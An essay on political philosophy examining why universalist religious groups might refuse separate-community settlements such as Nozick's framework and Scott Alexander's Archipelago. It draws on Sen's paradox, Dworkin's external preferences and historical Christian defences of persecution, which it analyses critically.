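# Why universalist religions may reject plans for separate, coexisting communities

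## What separate-community proposals promise, and to whom

In a separate-community settlement, groups with different values each govern their own community and may not impose on the others. Philosophers and essayists have proposed versions of it for half a century as a way to live with disagreements that argument seems unable to end, and some now propose it for a world transformed by advanced AI. Religious minorities are a natural audience because a group with its own territory, laws and schools no longer has to win elections or lawsuits to live by its scripture.

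A devout group may refuse an offer of its own separate community. Suppose a church is offered an island, full power to legislate there, and a guarantee that no outsider will ever interfere. Its members have no complaint about the island, but they refuse because the treaty forbids anyone to preach to the people on neighbouring islands, who have not heard the gospel. Judging whether this refusal makes sense, and whether other terms would win the church over, requires knowing what the offer contained. Three proposals, by Robert Nozick, Chandran Kukathas and Scott Alexander, cover much of the range of such offers.

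### Three versions of the offer

The best known comes at the end of Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Most of the book defends a minimal state, meaning one that protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does nothing more. In the last part Nozick tries to show that such a state would also be attractive. He begins with how much people differ. He lists some three dozen names, among them Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Hugh Hefner, the Lubavitcher Rebbe, Moses and the Buddha, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. He finds the idea incredible and concludes that utopia must be a framework for many utopias, in which people found whatever communities they like, join those that admit them and leave when they wish. (The Buddha is an awkward guest on that list, since he taught a path that he held would free anyone who followed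 it.)

The framework gives a central authority a limited role. It stops communities from invading one another, adjudicates disputes they cannot settle peacefully, and enforces each member's right to leave. Nozick admits that leaving is complicated for someone who has debts, family obligations or a punishment to serve. A community can be as illiberal within its borders as its members will accept. It may restrict which books circulate, regulate sexual conduct or require equal sharing with no opting out, because people may contract into restrictions that a government could not rightly impose on them. Communities then compete for members. Some fail, some split, and others copy the ones that flourish. A single way of life could even spread everywhere, provided that everyone chose it. This is an important concession to a missionary faith, which could still lawfully convert the whole world.

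Nozick sorts the people who might live under the framework into three groups by what they want for everyone else. Existential utopians want a certain kind of community to exist for those who care to live in it, and do not need others to follow. Nozick says they can support the framework wholeheartedly. Missionary utopians hope to persuade everyone to live in one kind of community but will not force them. He expects them to support the framework too, because they regard voluntary adherence as crucial, though they will not especially admire the variety it permits. Imperialistic utopians are ready to force everyone into one kind of community. He expects them to oppose the framework for as long as anyone disagrees with them, and remarks that one cannot satisfy everybody.

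Nozick gives the imperialist a serious argument in a footnote. Suppose that one pattern of life is best for everyone, including corrupt people, but that corrupt people will never choose it and humanity can never become uncorrupted. Then the best pattern has to be imposed forever. Nozick later answers that the people who hold this view are so obviously fallible themselves that few will give them the power to act on it. This is a good answer to a philosopher who has designed an ideal society, but it has less force against believers who take their law from revelation and already think human nature is fallen, although they too would need fallible people to interpret and enforce the law.

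People can support the framework without getting everything they want from it. In *The framework for utopia*, the philosopher Ralf Bader points out that Nozick outlaws only imperialist conduct, though critics often misread him as outlawing imperialist communities. Would-be conquerors may live in their own community by their own principles, and may keep their ambitions as long as they do not act on them. On Bader's analysis, the framework can guarantee everyone at once only the satisfaction of wishes about their own community. A wish about how other people live comes true only if those people happen to cooperate. So the missionary, whom Nozick counts as a supporter, is not fully satisfied as long as anyone holds a different view.

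Nozick acknowledged that knowing nonconformists exist somewhere in the country may make a person very unhappy, but wrote that this neither harms that person nor violates anyone's rights. He also described people who want a "doubly total" relationship, one that includes all people and every aspect of their lives. His examples, universal affection and a great common task, were secular, but a religion with a complete way of life and a message for the whole world fits the description at least as well. He replied that such people may try to unite kindred spirits but have no right to impose their unity on everyone else.

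In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), the political theorist Chandran Kukathas argued that the most basic interest people share, whatever their culture, is in living according to their conscience. From this he derived a freedom of association that lets people live together on whatever terms they accept. It includes the right to leave, because a group's authority over its members depends on their continued acquiescence. Kukathas pictured a good society as an archipelago of separate jurisdictions in a sea of mutual toleration. He wanted the state to keep the peace among them without trying to make its citizens autonomous, equal or culturally united.

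Kukathas followed this idea further than most liberals do. In his view, a group may leave its children without modern schooling, arrange their marriages or refuse conventional medicine, and outsiders may criticise but should not intervene by force. He accepted that some groups would treat their members badly, but he thought a central power strong enough to correct them all would be more dangerous, since it would impose one contested morality on every group. Critics reply that a right to leave is little use to someone with no money, no education and no relatives outside the group. For a conservative religious group, though, this is probably the most generous of the three offers, because the group keeps control over how it raises its young. In return, it must not use force against groups it considers heretical.

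The most explicit rules come from a blog post, Slate Star Codex's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. It is a thought experiment. A wizard reveals an unsettled archipelago and gives a free ship to any group of like-minded people large enough to start a colony. Some found communities where only wholesome films may play, some found communities that forbid slurs, and people who want to lose weight found one where nobody may leave open boxes of donuts lying around at work. The wizard then sets up a central government called UniGov and gives it these tasks:

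1. *No war.* Every community contributes to a common army, whose only job is to crush anyone who tries to invade another community.
2. *Control of spillovers.* If the carbon emissions of some communities threaten the others, UniGov makes them stop, by force if they refuse.
3. *No unwanted "memetic contamination".* Each community decides how much information it wants from outside, and nobody may force more on it. If a community rejects media that objectify women, no other may broadcast such media at it. If a community wants to live without modern technology, nobody may import televisions.
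4. *Guaranteed exit.* Anyone who wants to leave goes to a UniGov embassy and gets free transport out. If the community obstructs her or threatens her family, UniGov destroys it.
5. *A compulsory class for every child.* On top of strict laws about child-rearing, UniGov sends a teacher into every community to tell children what other communities exist, give them a "basic non-brainwashed view of the world", and explain where to ask for a way out. The list of communities opens with the capital, which takes in anyone.

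Another rule, on taxes, deals with parents who use one community's expensive schools and then move away to avoid paying for them. Alexander treats the scheme as a pure case for comparison with existing societies, and thinks they would do well to move a little way towards it. He does not offer it as a practical plan, since the real world has no empty frontier and most people have ties to where they live.

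### Whether the preacher may cross the border

Alexander mentions Nozick as a forerunner, but their similar-looking schemes differ greatly in what they allow missionaries to do. Under Nozick's, a missionary may not use force but may try to persuade the whole world. Under Alexander's third rule, any community can shut him out, and UniGov backs that decision. Alexander's own examples are broadcasts and television sets, not preachers, but the rule plainly covers preachers too, because it lets each community set its exact level of contact with outside ideas.

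The opening of the Slate Star Codex post gives the reason for the rule, arguing against a simple liberalism of leaving everyone free to say no. A cigarette billboard doesn't injure or rob anyone, but it shifts what people regard as normal, and more of them get cancer than if it had never gone up. The problem remains even though they chose to smoke. If that is right, a community might make the same argument about missionaries. Its members are free to ignore the preacher, but some will lose their parents' faith because he came, and he thinks they are the people he came to reach.

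Nozick's communities, like Alexander's, may close themselves off. They choose whom to admit, they can restrict books, and where members own their land jointly, they can make rules for anyone who enters it. A Nozickian community could therefore turn away a missionary and confiscate his tracts. But Nozick does not promise communities help against speech from outside. His central authority has no task of silencing a radio station across the border, although it would presumably have to hear the dispute if the two communities could not settle it themselves. Closure in his scheme is a rule among people who agreed to it, whereas Alexander's scheme also obliges everyone outside to respect it.

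A separate-community settlement can be open or sealed. An open settlement bans force between communities but allows preaching across their borders, while a sealed settlement lets each community refuse all outside preaching and media. Alexander's proposal is sealed. Nozick's is open in its general law but leaves room for local closures. Kukathas's archipelago is harder to classify but seems closer to the open type. Freedom of association lets a group decide whom it receives and what its members may read, but he did not want the kind of central power that would police what outsiders say.

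Alexander's proposal lets communities close themselves off, except that UniGov, the central government, sends a teacher to tell every child about all the other communities. A missionary faith thus gets a brief description from a civil servant, which is a poor substitute for a preacher. A group that wants only to be left alone has the opposite complaint, since the law makes its schools accept someone else's idea of an unbrainwashed education. Nozick raised the problem but didn't solve it: children must somehow learn what alternatives exist, yet their community may think it vital that they not hear of the place a hundred miles away with great sexual freedom. Kukathas would have left the decision to the family. A right to leave means little to a child who has never heard that there is anywhere to go, so anyone designing a system of closed communities has to choose between these positions.

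Someone drafting a plan for separate communities cannot find a neutral rule for speech between them. Allowing it favors a faith that wants to preach over one that wants quiet, and blocking it does the opposite. Two groups may therefore be unable to sign the same treaty even if both have given up force entirely.

### Which religions have a reason to refuse

The groups most likely to turn down a sealed settlement are those that follow a universalist religion, one that holds its message, means of salvation or law to be meant for all people. In Christianity, the risen Jesus tells his followers at the end of Matthew's Gospel to make disciples of all nations. The Qur'an presents Muhammad as a messenger to all humanity and tells him to invite people to the way of God. In early Buddhist scripture, the Buddha sends out his first monks, no two by the same road, to teach for the welfare of the many.

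Believers in the same religion may still demand different things. Many Protestants once held that the command in Matthew bound only the apostles, a view the Baptist William Carey argued against in a 1792 pamphlet. Today some churches send missionaries to every country that will admit them, while others have largely turned to relief work and dialogue. Muslims disagree about whether the duty to invite others falls on each believer or on the community as a whole, and about how far Islamic law should apply to non-Muslims. Some Buddhist organisations actively recruit, while the present Dalai Lama has often advised Westerners to keep the religion they grew up in. Whether "Christianity" or "Islam" could accept a settlement is therefore too coarse a question, because the answer will vary by church, school and movement, and often between members of one congregation.

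Even within one religion, groups differ widely in how much they seek converts. The Amish read the same Gospel of Matthew as other Christians, but most Amish communities seek few converts or none, and they grow because they have large families and keep most of their children. Some other religious groups are stricter. The Druze have admitted no converts since the eleventh century, and many Parsis, the Zoroastrians of India, reject conversion into their community. Such groups come close to what Nozick calls existential utopians. They want their own way of life to survive, and a settlement that guarantees its survival gives them most of what they want from politics.

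They would still have concerns about the terms. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), Amish parents won the right at the United States Supreme Court to keep their children out of school after the eighth grade. Parents like these would be unlikely to welcome UniGov's compulsory class, and free transport out might trouble them as well. One contribution to a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's later blog, attributes the cohesion of the Amish and of Hasidic Jews to members having so much to lose by leaving that most stay. If so, a government that pays for the journey weakens one of the things that hold the community together. These objections concern the group's own children and its own survival, however, so a drafter can meet them by adjusting the terms on schooling and exit, as Kukathas's version already does.

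The church on the island objects for a different reason. It has what one may call an other-regarding commitment, which can be fulfilled only by what happens to people or places outside the group's own community, so no improvement to the island will satisfy it. It is uncertain how many people hold such commitments. In *Subversive Innovation*, the libertarian writer Max Borders speculates that most people who care about politics at all are imperialistic utopians, even in the United States. His evidence is the tone of the media, which he calls anecdotal, and a drafter can learn almost nothing from it about religious believers.

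Nozick's three types are useful here, but they do not cover everything a universalist religion may want. They classify people by whether they want others to adopt their way of life and by what means. They leave out a believer who would convert nobody but cannot give up a particular hill or tomb in another community's territory. They also group together two kinds of missionary. One believes she must offer her faith to others and has done her duty once they have heard it, so an open settlement gives her everything she needs. The other will not rest until they accept it, and an open settlement gives her only a chance of that.

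Alexander expects the islanders to get along. He imagines the citizens of Christiantopia as ardent patriots of the Archipelago who oppose Atheistopia only the way Democrats oppose Republicans, as rivals within a larger whole that both are proud of. Some Christians would feel that way. But a Christian who believes that the people of Atheistopia are going to hell has more at stake than a party loyalist does, and the third rule forbids her to warn them.

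## Sorting religious aims by how far they reach

To judge whether a faith could accept a settlement, a drafter can ask what would have to be true for each of the faith's commitments to be fulfilled. An Orthodox Jewish community keeps the Sabbath if its own members rest on Saturday, whatever happens on other islands. The church that turned down its island may be no stricter and no readier to use force, but it succeeds only if people elsewhere have heard the gospel.

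### The assumption that makes separation look easy

The idea that a good island for each group will satisfy everyone depends on an assumption called separability. In its simplest form, it means that a group judges how the world is going only by what happens in its own community. Let xᵢ stand for everything that happens in the community of group i, and Vᵢ for how good the group thinks the world is overall. Then

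Vᵢ = uᵢ(xᵢ)

where uᵢ is the group's rating of its own community. Other communities do not appear in the equation at all. If it held for every group, a designer could plan one island at a time, and would have finished once each group had an island it liked.

A group that fits this equation can still care a great deal about the treaty. For example, uᵢ(xᵢ) already includes Amish objections to compulsory classes and to free transport out of the community.

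Economists also work with a looser condition. Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues (2009), in *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium*, asked when people who care about one another will nevertheless behave in a market as if they cared only about themselves. Under some technical assumptions, they do so exactly when their preferences have the form

Vᵢ(mᵢ(xᵢ), x₋ᵢ, B)

Here xᵢ is what person i consumes, x₋ᵢ is what everyone else consumes, and B lists what each person could have afforded. The inner function mᵢ ranks the person's own consumption, and that ranking stays the same whatever the others have. The outer function still depends on how the others fare, which can make her happier or more miserable without changing what she buys, so nobody could tell from her purchases whether she was selfish, generous or envious.

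Two religious communities can govern themselves in the same way even if only one is troubled by what happens outside it. Imagine two islands with the same laws, schools and church attendance. The people on one are content, while those on the other grieve that their neighbours will never hear the gospel, though this doesn't change how they run their own affairs. An inspector who looked only at how each island governs itself would count both as successes, and would learn of the grief only by asking about it or by watching what people do at the border.

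Some universalist religions will not meet even the looser condition, because what they want for their own community depends on what is happening in others. For example, a church might spend its tithes on a missionary college until every nation has heard the gospel, and on almshouses afterwards.

### Five kinds of commitment

Other-regarding commitments come in at least five kinds, and each adds a term to the first equation:

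Vᵢ = uᵢ(xᵢ) + Gᵢ + Dᵢ + Aᵢ + Pᵢ + Lᵢ

1. *Concern for outsiders' good (Gᵢ).* Believers want outsiders to fare well, by the believers' own understanding of what is good for people. For many Christians and Muslims, that includes salvation. It does not matter who brings the good about.
2. *A duty to act towards outsiders (Dᵢ).* Believers must do something for outsiders, such as feed them, heal them or pray for them. Prayer needs nobody's permission. A duty to preach, meaning an obligation on believers to offer their faith to others, needs somebody within earshot, but believers can meet it even if nobody converts.
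3. *A goal about how everyone lives (Aᵢ).* The most ambitious is the goal of universal adherence, the aim that everyone should in fact accept the faith or live under its law. It remains out of reach while any community holds out.
4. *A claim to a particular place (Pᵢ).* Believers need to visit or control a certain hill, tomb or temple site, which may lie in someone else's territory. They may be indifferent to how the people around it live, but no other piece of land will do.
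5. *A claim of legal authority (Lᵢ).* Believers hold that a divine law binds outsiders, or that their courts have jurisdiction beyond their own borders. Outsiders could comply with such a law without believing a word of the faith behind it.

One religion may have all five aims, and believers often run them together. Someone who says "we must bring the nations to God" could mean any of the first three, or the fifth. Unusual cases help to separate them. Suppose every outsider has heard a full and fair account of the faith and rejected it. The preachers have done their duty, but the goal of universal adherence has failed completely. Now suppose people on a remote island take up the faith after a crate of scriptures washes ashore, before any missionary has landed. The goal has been met there without any preacher's help. Concern for outsiders' good is distinct from both the duty and the goal.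 A believer who thinks God saves righteous unbelievers may feel no anxiety about neighbours who never convert, and may still think she has a duty to share the message with them.

Dufwenberg and colleagues make a similar distinction between caring about what other people can do and caring about how they end up. For example, one person wants every family to be able to afford child care, whether or not they use it, while another cares only about how many children attend. If child care becomes affordable for every family but no more children enrol, only the first person gets what she wanted.

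Opening a border to preachers changes only what outsiders can hear. A group that seeks universal adherence therefore gains only the converts its preachers can win, which may be very few among neighbours with a settled faith of their own. If the border closes, the group loses only the converts it would have made, so it may lose less than one would expect.

Many believers would refuse to preach less in exchange for a better island, although the plus signs in the equation suggest that a group could accept such a trade. Congleton (2020), in *Governance by True Believers*, models people with "supreme" duties, which they rank above comfort, wealth and sometimes life itself. They fulfill the highest duty first, put whatever time and money remain toward the next, and spend only what is left on ordinary pleasures. No improvement in uᵢ makes up for a treaty that forbids them to perform a supreme duty,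 so an additive formula gives the wrong answer for them. A drafter therefore has to ask believers whether any island would be good enough to make up for a ban on preaching.

It also matters whether believers can ever finish a duty. Congleton calls a duty bounded if a believer can complete it with limited resources, as when she must pray for a few minutes several times a day. An unbounded duty takes all the resources she has. He imagines a deity who is pleased by every additional prayer, and points out that a worshipper should then put supporting organisations that get other people to pray ahead of praying herself, so a duty that seemed private depends mostly on what others do. Even a bounded duty can become unbounded in an emergency, so what a group tells a drafter in quiet times may not hold once, say, its fellow believers abroad are persecuted.

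How much a faith demands of its members is a poor guide to how far its aims reach. A monk may give his whole life to prayer and want nothing from other communities, while someone who attends church twice a year may still want scripture to govern everyone's marriages. Congleton builds on the work of the economist Peter Bernholz, who studied totalitarian regimes and found that the believers behind them wanted a society in which everyone held the same supreme values. Congleton thinks this is true of only some systems of supreme duties, and notes that others may include tolerance among those duties.

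### Three invented groups

An invented example shows how these differences affect the choice between a sealed settlement and an open one. Three religious groups each score outcomes on their own scale, from 0 for the worst outcome they can foresee to 100 for the best.

| Group | Sealed settlement | Open settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Insular group | 95 | 70 |
| Group with a duty to preach | 60 | 90 |
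| Group with a goal of universal adherence | 50 | 60 |

The insular group cares only about its own community, and it loses 25 points under the open settlement because missionaries can then reach its children. The group with a duty to preach has a good island either way, but it gains 30 points when it may also preach elsewhere. The group with a goal of universal adherence gains only 10, since it expects most of its neighbours to listen but not convert.

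The scores can be compared only within a row, because nothing fixes how much a point on one group's scale is worth on another's. The columns add up to 205 for the sealed settlement and 220 for the open one, but if the insular group's points counted double, the totals would be 300 and 290, reversing the order. Within rows, neither settlement is better for everyone, because moving from either one to the other leaves at least one group worse off.

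The second and third groups would probably look like allies during the negotiations, since both want open borders. Once everybody has signed, though, one has nearly everything it hoped for, while the other is still 40 points short of its ideal. Whether that group honours a truce may depend on how the 60 points it has compare with what it expects from a fight. A drafter who recorded only which treaty each group preferred would miss this difference.

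### Sen's paradox with a heretical scroll

Even with better terms on preaching, the drafter would face a more general difficulty caused by people's wishes about other people's affairs. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, the economist Amartya Sen (1970) proved that no rule for turning individual preferences into social choices can meet three modest conditions. The rule must work whatever people prefer. If everyone prefers one outcome to another, society must prefer it too (the Pareto principle). And at least two people must each have some matter on which their own preference settles what society prefers.

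Sen illustrated this with a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. A prude wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let a more impressionable man read it. The other man, usually known as Lewd, would enjoy reading the book, but would get more enjoyment from the thought of the prude having to read it.

Suppose a religious case with the same structure. Two communities, the Elders and the Seekers, find the only copy of an ancient scroll that contradicts the Elders' scripture. There are three possible outcomes: the Elders' scholars study it, the Seekers study it, or nobody does. The Elders would prefer that nobody study it. Failing that, they would rather have their own trained scholars study it than let it lead the Seekers astray. The Seekers most want the Elders to study it, because they think it would shake the Elders' certainty. Their second choice is to study it themselves,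 and their last is for it to go unread.

Together, the conditions rank every outcome below one of the others. What the Elders read is their own business, and they would rather put the scroll in the jar than study it, so putting it in the jar ranks above the Elders studying it. What the Seekers read is their own business too, and they would rather study the scroll than have nobody study it, so the Seekers studying it ranks above putting it in the jar. But both communities would rather have the Elders study the scroll than the Seekers, so by the Pareto principle the Elders studying it ranks above the Seekers studying it.

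The circle disappears if each community cares only about its own reading. The Elders want not to read the scroll, the Seekers want to read it, and neither has a view on what the other does. So the Seekers read it, the Elders don't, and nobody would change anything. With separable preferences like these, self-government and the Pareto principle lead to the same outcome, which is why separate communities look so attractive to anyone who assumes separability.

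Only some quarrels over other people's affairs produce a circle. Sen's theorem shows that no method works for every possible combination of wishes, though many combinations are harmless. But a drafter cannot promise in advance both that each community will decide its own affairs and that the communities will never all prefer some other outcome to the one they get.

The two communities could try to escape this problem with a contract in which the Elders agree to study the scroll and the Seekers agree to leave it to them. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) discusses the corresponding bargain in Sen's story, in which Prude alone reads the book, and whether an outcome can be illiberal when both men have agreed to it. If both sides signed freely, it's hard to see who has a complaint. But the contract would have to be enforced, because once the Elders have the scroll, they would prefer to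 put it back in its jar. An official would have to sit in their library and make sure they read it, and a separate-community settlement exists largely to keep such officials out.

It may be better to apply the unanimity test only to the choice of treaty, and to settle later questions according to each community's rights. That keeps the officials out of the library. But communities will sometimes be stuck with results that none of them would have chosen, and they will have no remedy under the treaty.

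### Leaving out wishes about other people

A more drastic solution is to stop counting wishes about other people's lives. In 1977 the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished people's personal preferences, about what they themselves do or get, from their external preferences, about what others do or get (BLTC Research, *Preference*). He argued that a government which tries to satisfy its citizens' preferences should count only the personal ones. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, calls this sort of filtering "laundering preferences".

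Dworkin's fullest defence came four years later, in *Is There a Right to Pornography?*, which starts from a government that weighs everyone's preferences equally. He then supposes that many citizens love a woman called Sarah so much that they want her preferences to count twice. If officials treat that wish like any other, Sarah ends up with more than her share, and the rule of equal weight undermines itself. A Nazi who wants Jews to have less because they are Jews raises the same problem in a vicious form. The principle of equal weight implies that the Nazi is wrong about justice, so officials who accept the principle can't also have a duty to work for what he wants.

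The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that counting the wishes of Sarah's admirers counts nobody twice, and that ignoring those wishes would count the admirers for too little. Dworkin replied that preferences are not like votes. A man who gives Sarah his only vote has none left for himself, but a man who adds wishes about Sarah to his wishes about his own life loses nothing, and has more influence on the total than someone who never thinks about her. Similarly, if every wish counts, a universalist church on a large archipelago has a say over every island, while an insular group has a say over only one.

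Dworkin was writing about censorship and did not work out how his distinction between personal and external preferences would apply to missionaries. Of the five kinds of commitment, it excludes three as external: concern for outsiders' good, goals about how everyone lives and claims of legal authority over outsiders. A duty to preach mostly remains, because preaching is something the believer does. Her neighbours' wish for peace and quiet is also personal, so the distinction does not settle their dispute with her. Claims to a holy place can involve both kinds of preference, since the wish to pray at a tomb is personal but the wish that nobody else should pray there is external. A drafter who cites Dworkin as a reason to choose a sealed settlement over an open one therefore also needs an argument about whose personal preference should give way.

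There is a good case for leaving out at least some external wishes, and religious minorities have more reason than most to accept it. A small sect lives among people who may find its rites absurd or its teaching about hell cruel to children. If the sect's wishes about its neighbours count, so do the neighbours' wishes about the sect, and there are many more neighbours. A settlement that tried to satisfy some external wishes would also ruin everyone. Dufwenberg and colleagues describe a "hateful society" of two people, each of whom minds the other's well-being twice as much as he values his own. Both would rather waste all their goods than share them equally. Two sects that hated each other this much would prefer two barren islands to two equally fertile ones, but nobody thinks a drafter should give them the barren ones.

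Dworkin says citizens may campaign and vote for whatever they think just, including foreign aid and other causes that bring them no benefit. He objects only when someone treats people's desire for others to have something as a reason to impose it on them. So the church may still argue that its gospel is true.

The church has a strong answer, most of which comes from the philosopher David Lewis. His *Mill and Milquetoast* (1989) imagines an Inquisitor who is kind, intelligent and aware that he could be mistaken. The Inquisitor accepts every harm of persecution that believers and unbelievers could agree on, from secret police to the insult of having someone else decide what you may hear. But he thinks the list is incomplete, because heresy spreads by contact and leads to damnation, which is infinitely worse than anything on it. Leaving aside whether his wager on salvation is sound, a drafter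 doesn't answer him by saying that damnation doesn't count because it happens to other people, since that only excludes the consideration he cares about most.

Lewis is equally critical of people who agree to set aside their own convictions. He names them after Caspar Milquetoast, a timid cartoon character who holds strong opinions but ignores them in public to avoid a quarrel. Lewis allows that some liberals set their convictions aside on principle. A believer may hold such a principle, but a drafter has no right to assume that she does.

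Another reply is Dworkin's own concession that his argument does not apply to a "thin theory" that only helps people with rival political views to choose a constitution. Such a theory could give even the Nazi's political preferences equal weight without contradicting itself, because it is still neutral on what justice requires. The drafter of a separate-community settlement is doing something close to this, at least while looking for terms that everyone will sign. She can no longer refuse external wishes on the ground that counting them would be self-contradictory, though she may still have other good reasons to refuse some of them, such as protecting minorities.

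The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* suggests a different justification on Nozick's behalf, that would-be conquerors should give up their ambitions because free experiment is the best way to find out how to live. Like his appeal to human fallibility, this argument has less force against believers who take their answer from revelation.

Lewis does not conclude that the Inquisitor should have his way. People who think the Inquisitor dangerously wrong can stop him, as they put up nets to keep sharks away from a beach. This is defensible, and Dworkin's concern for the minority helps to defend it, but it does not satisfy the Inquisitor.

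The same goes for the third group in the invented example. Suppose the drafter ignores that group's wishes about other communities and asks only how it rates its own island. Under a sealed settlement, the group might answer 95, the same as the insular group's score. But its members still have those wishes about their neighbours, so they rate the settlement itself at 50 and will use that score to decide whether to sign.

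## Weighing concern for other people's salvation

A group may refuse a separate island out of concern for outsiders' good, the term Gᵢ in its rating of the world. For more than a thousand years, Christian writers used this gentle-sounding reason to defend fines, exile and execution. Their concern rested on salvific exclusivism, the belief that God excludes some people from salvation, often those outside the true faith. A believer who holds it may see her neighbours as people asleep in a burning house. She wants to rescue them without running their lives, but under a separate-community settlement she would have to watch from a distance.

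### Force as a form of rescue

Augustine, a bishop in Roman North Africa, came to this argument late. His opponents were the Donatists, African Christians who had broken with the Catholic Church a century earlier over clergy accused of surrendering the scriptures to Roman persecutors. At first he thought the Church should fight them only with arguments, because force would fill it with people pretending to be Catholics. In *Letter 93*, written in 408 to a bishop from a Donatist splinter group, he said he had changed his mind after his colleagues showed him whole cities, including his home town, that had turned Catholic for fear of the emperors' laws and now detested their old views.

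Augustine did not think fear could make anyone believe, but he thought it made people examine a truth they had been content to ignore, or gave them an excuse to break with custom and family. He wrote that fear without teaching would be tyranny, but that many people were too set in their ways to be moved by teaching alone. To support this, he cited a parable in Luke's Gospel in which a householder tells his servants to search the roads and hedges for guests for his feast and "compel them to come in". He also compared the Donatists to a man delirious with fever who is running towards his death. The man will see a friend who ties him down as an enemy until the fever passes.

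Some years later a Donatist priest threw himself down a well to avoid being made a Catholic, and Catholics pulled him out. In *Letter 173*, Augustine asked him who would have praised them if they had respected his wishes and let him die. Augustine argued that if love requires us to save someone's body against his will, it requires us all the more to save his soul.

The priest could have answered that both sides agreed about the danger of being in a well but not about the danger of being outside the Catholic Church. The comparison assumes Augustine was right about the Church. The gratitude of converts was better evidence for his view, but they expressed it under laws that punished anyone who went back.

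Thomas Aquinas, writing in the thirteenth century, was more concerned with the people a heretic might lead astray. In the *Summa Theologica*, he compared heretics with counterfeiters. He argued that princes execute forgers for corrupting money, which only supports life in this world, so they have more reason to execute people who corrupt the faith, which gives life to the soul. In his account, the Church warns a heretic twice in the hope of winning him back. If he remains stubborn, it gives up on him, looks to the salvation of others and hands him to the secular courts. A heretic who repents, relapses and repents again receives absolution but is still executed, because sparing him might encourage others to lapse.

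Aquinas held that nobody should force people who had never been Christians, such as pagans and Jews, to believe, since belief depends on the will. But he allowed Christians to use force, even war, to stop them from hindering the faith by blasphemy, persecution or "evil persuasions". Heretics and apostates had once accepted the faith, so he thought the authorities could hold them to it, as they might hold a man to a vow.

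In October 1553 the authorities in Geneva burned Michael Servetus for denying the Trinity. John Calvin, the city's leading reformer, had asked for him to be beheaded instead, but defended the execution in a treatise the following year. In a passage quoted by the philosopher Craig Duncan in *The Persecutor's Wager* (2007), Calvin complained that people who pardon heretics save the wolves and expose the sheep, since heretics "murder souls". Calvin also taught that God had already decided who would be saved, which makes it hard to see how anyone could murder a soul. Roger Williams, the founder of Rhode Island, argued in 1644 that heresy must then be harmless. The Puritan minister John Cotton answered that, by the same reasoning, a magistrate need not fight the plague, because God already knows who will die of it.

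Calvin had a second argument that did not depend on anyone's salvation. The church historian Philip Schaff, in *Calvin's Defence of the Death Penalty for Heretics*, quotes a passage in which Calvin says that God loses the honour due to him unless believers put piety before every human duty. When God's glory is at stake, "humanity must be almost obliterated from our memories". A drafter needs to know which of these arguments a group accepts, because separating communities partly protects believers from being led astray but does not answer the second argument, under which blasphemy dishonours God equally wherever it happens.

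### Living next to the damned

If Augustine was right, a believer who leaves her neighbours alone is failing them. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought people who believed this were dangerous neighbours. In *The Social Contract* (1762), he wrote that nobody can live peacefully beside people "we regard as damned". Anyone who loved such people, he argued, would be hating the God who punishes them, so believers have to convert their neighbours or torment them. He wanted the state to expel anyone who said there was no salvation outside the Church.

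He made one exception, for a state that is itself the Church and has the pontiff as its prince. His reason for expelling exclusivists also applies between islands, because they can see people on other islands as damned too, even though the exception looks like an early argument for giving them their own island. Earlier in the same chapter, he warned that an exclusive and tyrannical national religion puts a people in a natural state of war with all others.

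Rousseau's claim is too strong as psychology. Marcar's *Can't We Just Be Civil?* contrasts him with Williams, who compared society to a ship whose passengers could quarrel fiercely about religion and still travel together. Williams expected believers to tell their neighbours they were damned, rudely if need be, and thought a decent society should protect their freedom to do so. Marcar also reads Rousseau as objecting to certainty about who is damned rather than to belief in damnation. On that reading, a believer who leaves that judgement to God could stay in Rousseau's state. Williams shows that peace is possible even without that humility, though one unusually tolerant Puritan is little evidence of how most exclusivists behave.

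### The Persecutor's Wager

Duncan imagines a benevolent official who chooses whichever policy has the greatest expected total well-being, counting the next life as well as this one. This extends Pascal's wager, in which a person bets on God for the sake of his own soul, to a bet made on everyone's behalf. The argument does not require believers to hate anyone or to be certain of anything.

In the simplest version, either there is a Christian God who saves only orthodox Christians, or there is no god at all. Nobody goes to hell, and people who are not saved simply cease to exist. The official can grant religious liberty or enforce Christianity by penalising everyone else. The calculation uses these quantities:

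- *p* is the probability that the exclusive God exists.
- *S* is the well-being that one saved person enjoys in the afterlife.
- *c* is the number of citizens who would die as Christians in good standing under liberty.
- *ΔC* is the change in that number under enforcement. It includes converts, and also Christians who would otherwise have drifted away.
- *A* is the difference that enforcement makes to expected well-being in this world. Persecution hurts people, so A is normally a large negative number.

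Under liberty, c people receive S if God exists, and nobody receives anything if he does not. The expected otherworldly value is therefore

EV(liberty) = p · S · c

Enforcement changes the number of saved people from c to c + ΔC, which gives

EV(enforcement) = p · S · (c + ΔC)

Subtracting the first from the second leaves p · S · ΔC. Once the official adds what happens in this world, enforcement beats liberty exactly when

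p · S · ΔC + A > 0

Suppose she is a sceptic who puts p at 0.001. She expects enforcement to gain 1,000 souls and to reduce well-being in this world by 1,000,000 units, so A = −1,000,000. Since 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, enforcement has the higher expected value if S is greater than 1,000,000. If a unit is one good year of ordinary life, heaven has to be worth more than a million good years, and believers commonly expect it to last forever. For a believer who puts p at 0.9, the threshold is only about 1,111.

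The official can also reduce the harm by persecuting more gently. Duncan's example is the eighteenth-century Dutch Republic, which let Catholics worship in unmarked private buildings but barred them from political office and municipal jobs. They did not revolt, and they surely suffered less than Servetus. The formula therefore justifies mild persecution more easily than burnings, provided that it still wins or keeps some souls.

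The arithmetic breaks down if S is infinite, as it seems natural to make it. As long as some citizens are Christians, liberty also has infinite expected value, so neither policy has a higher expected value than the other. Duncan illustrates the difficulty with a "hell-bomb" that will cause infinite misery if it explodes. Carefully defusing it and kicking it both carry some risk of an explosion, so both have an infinitely bad expected value, yet kicking it would be insane.

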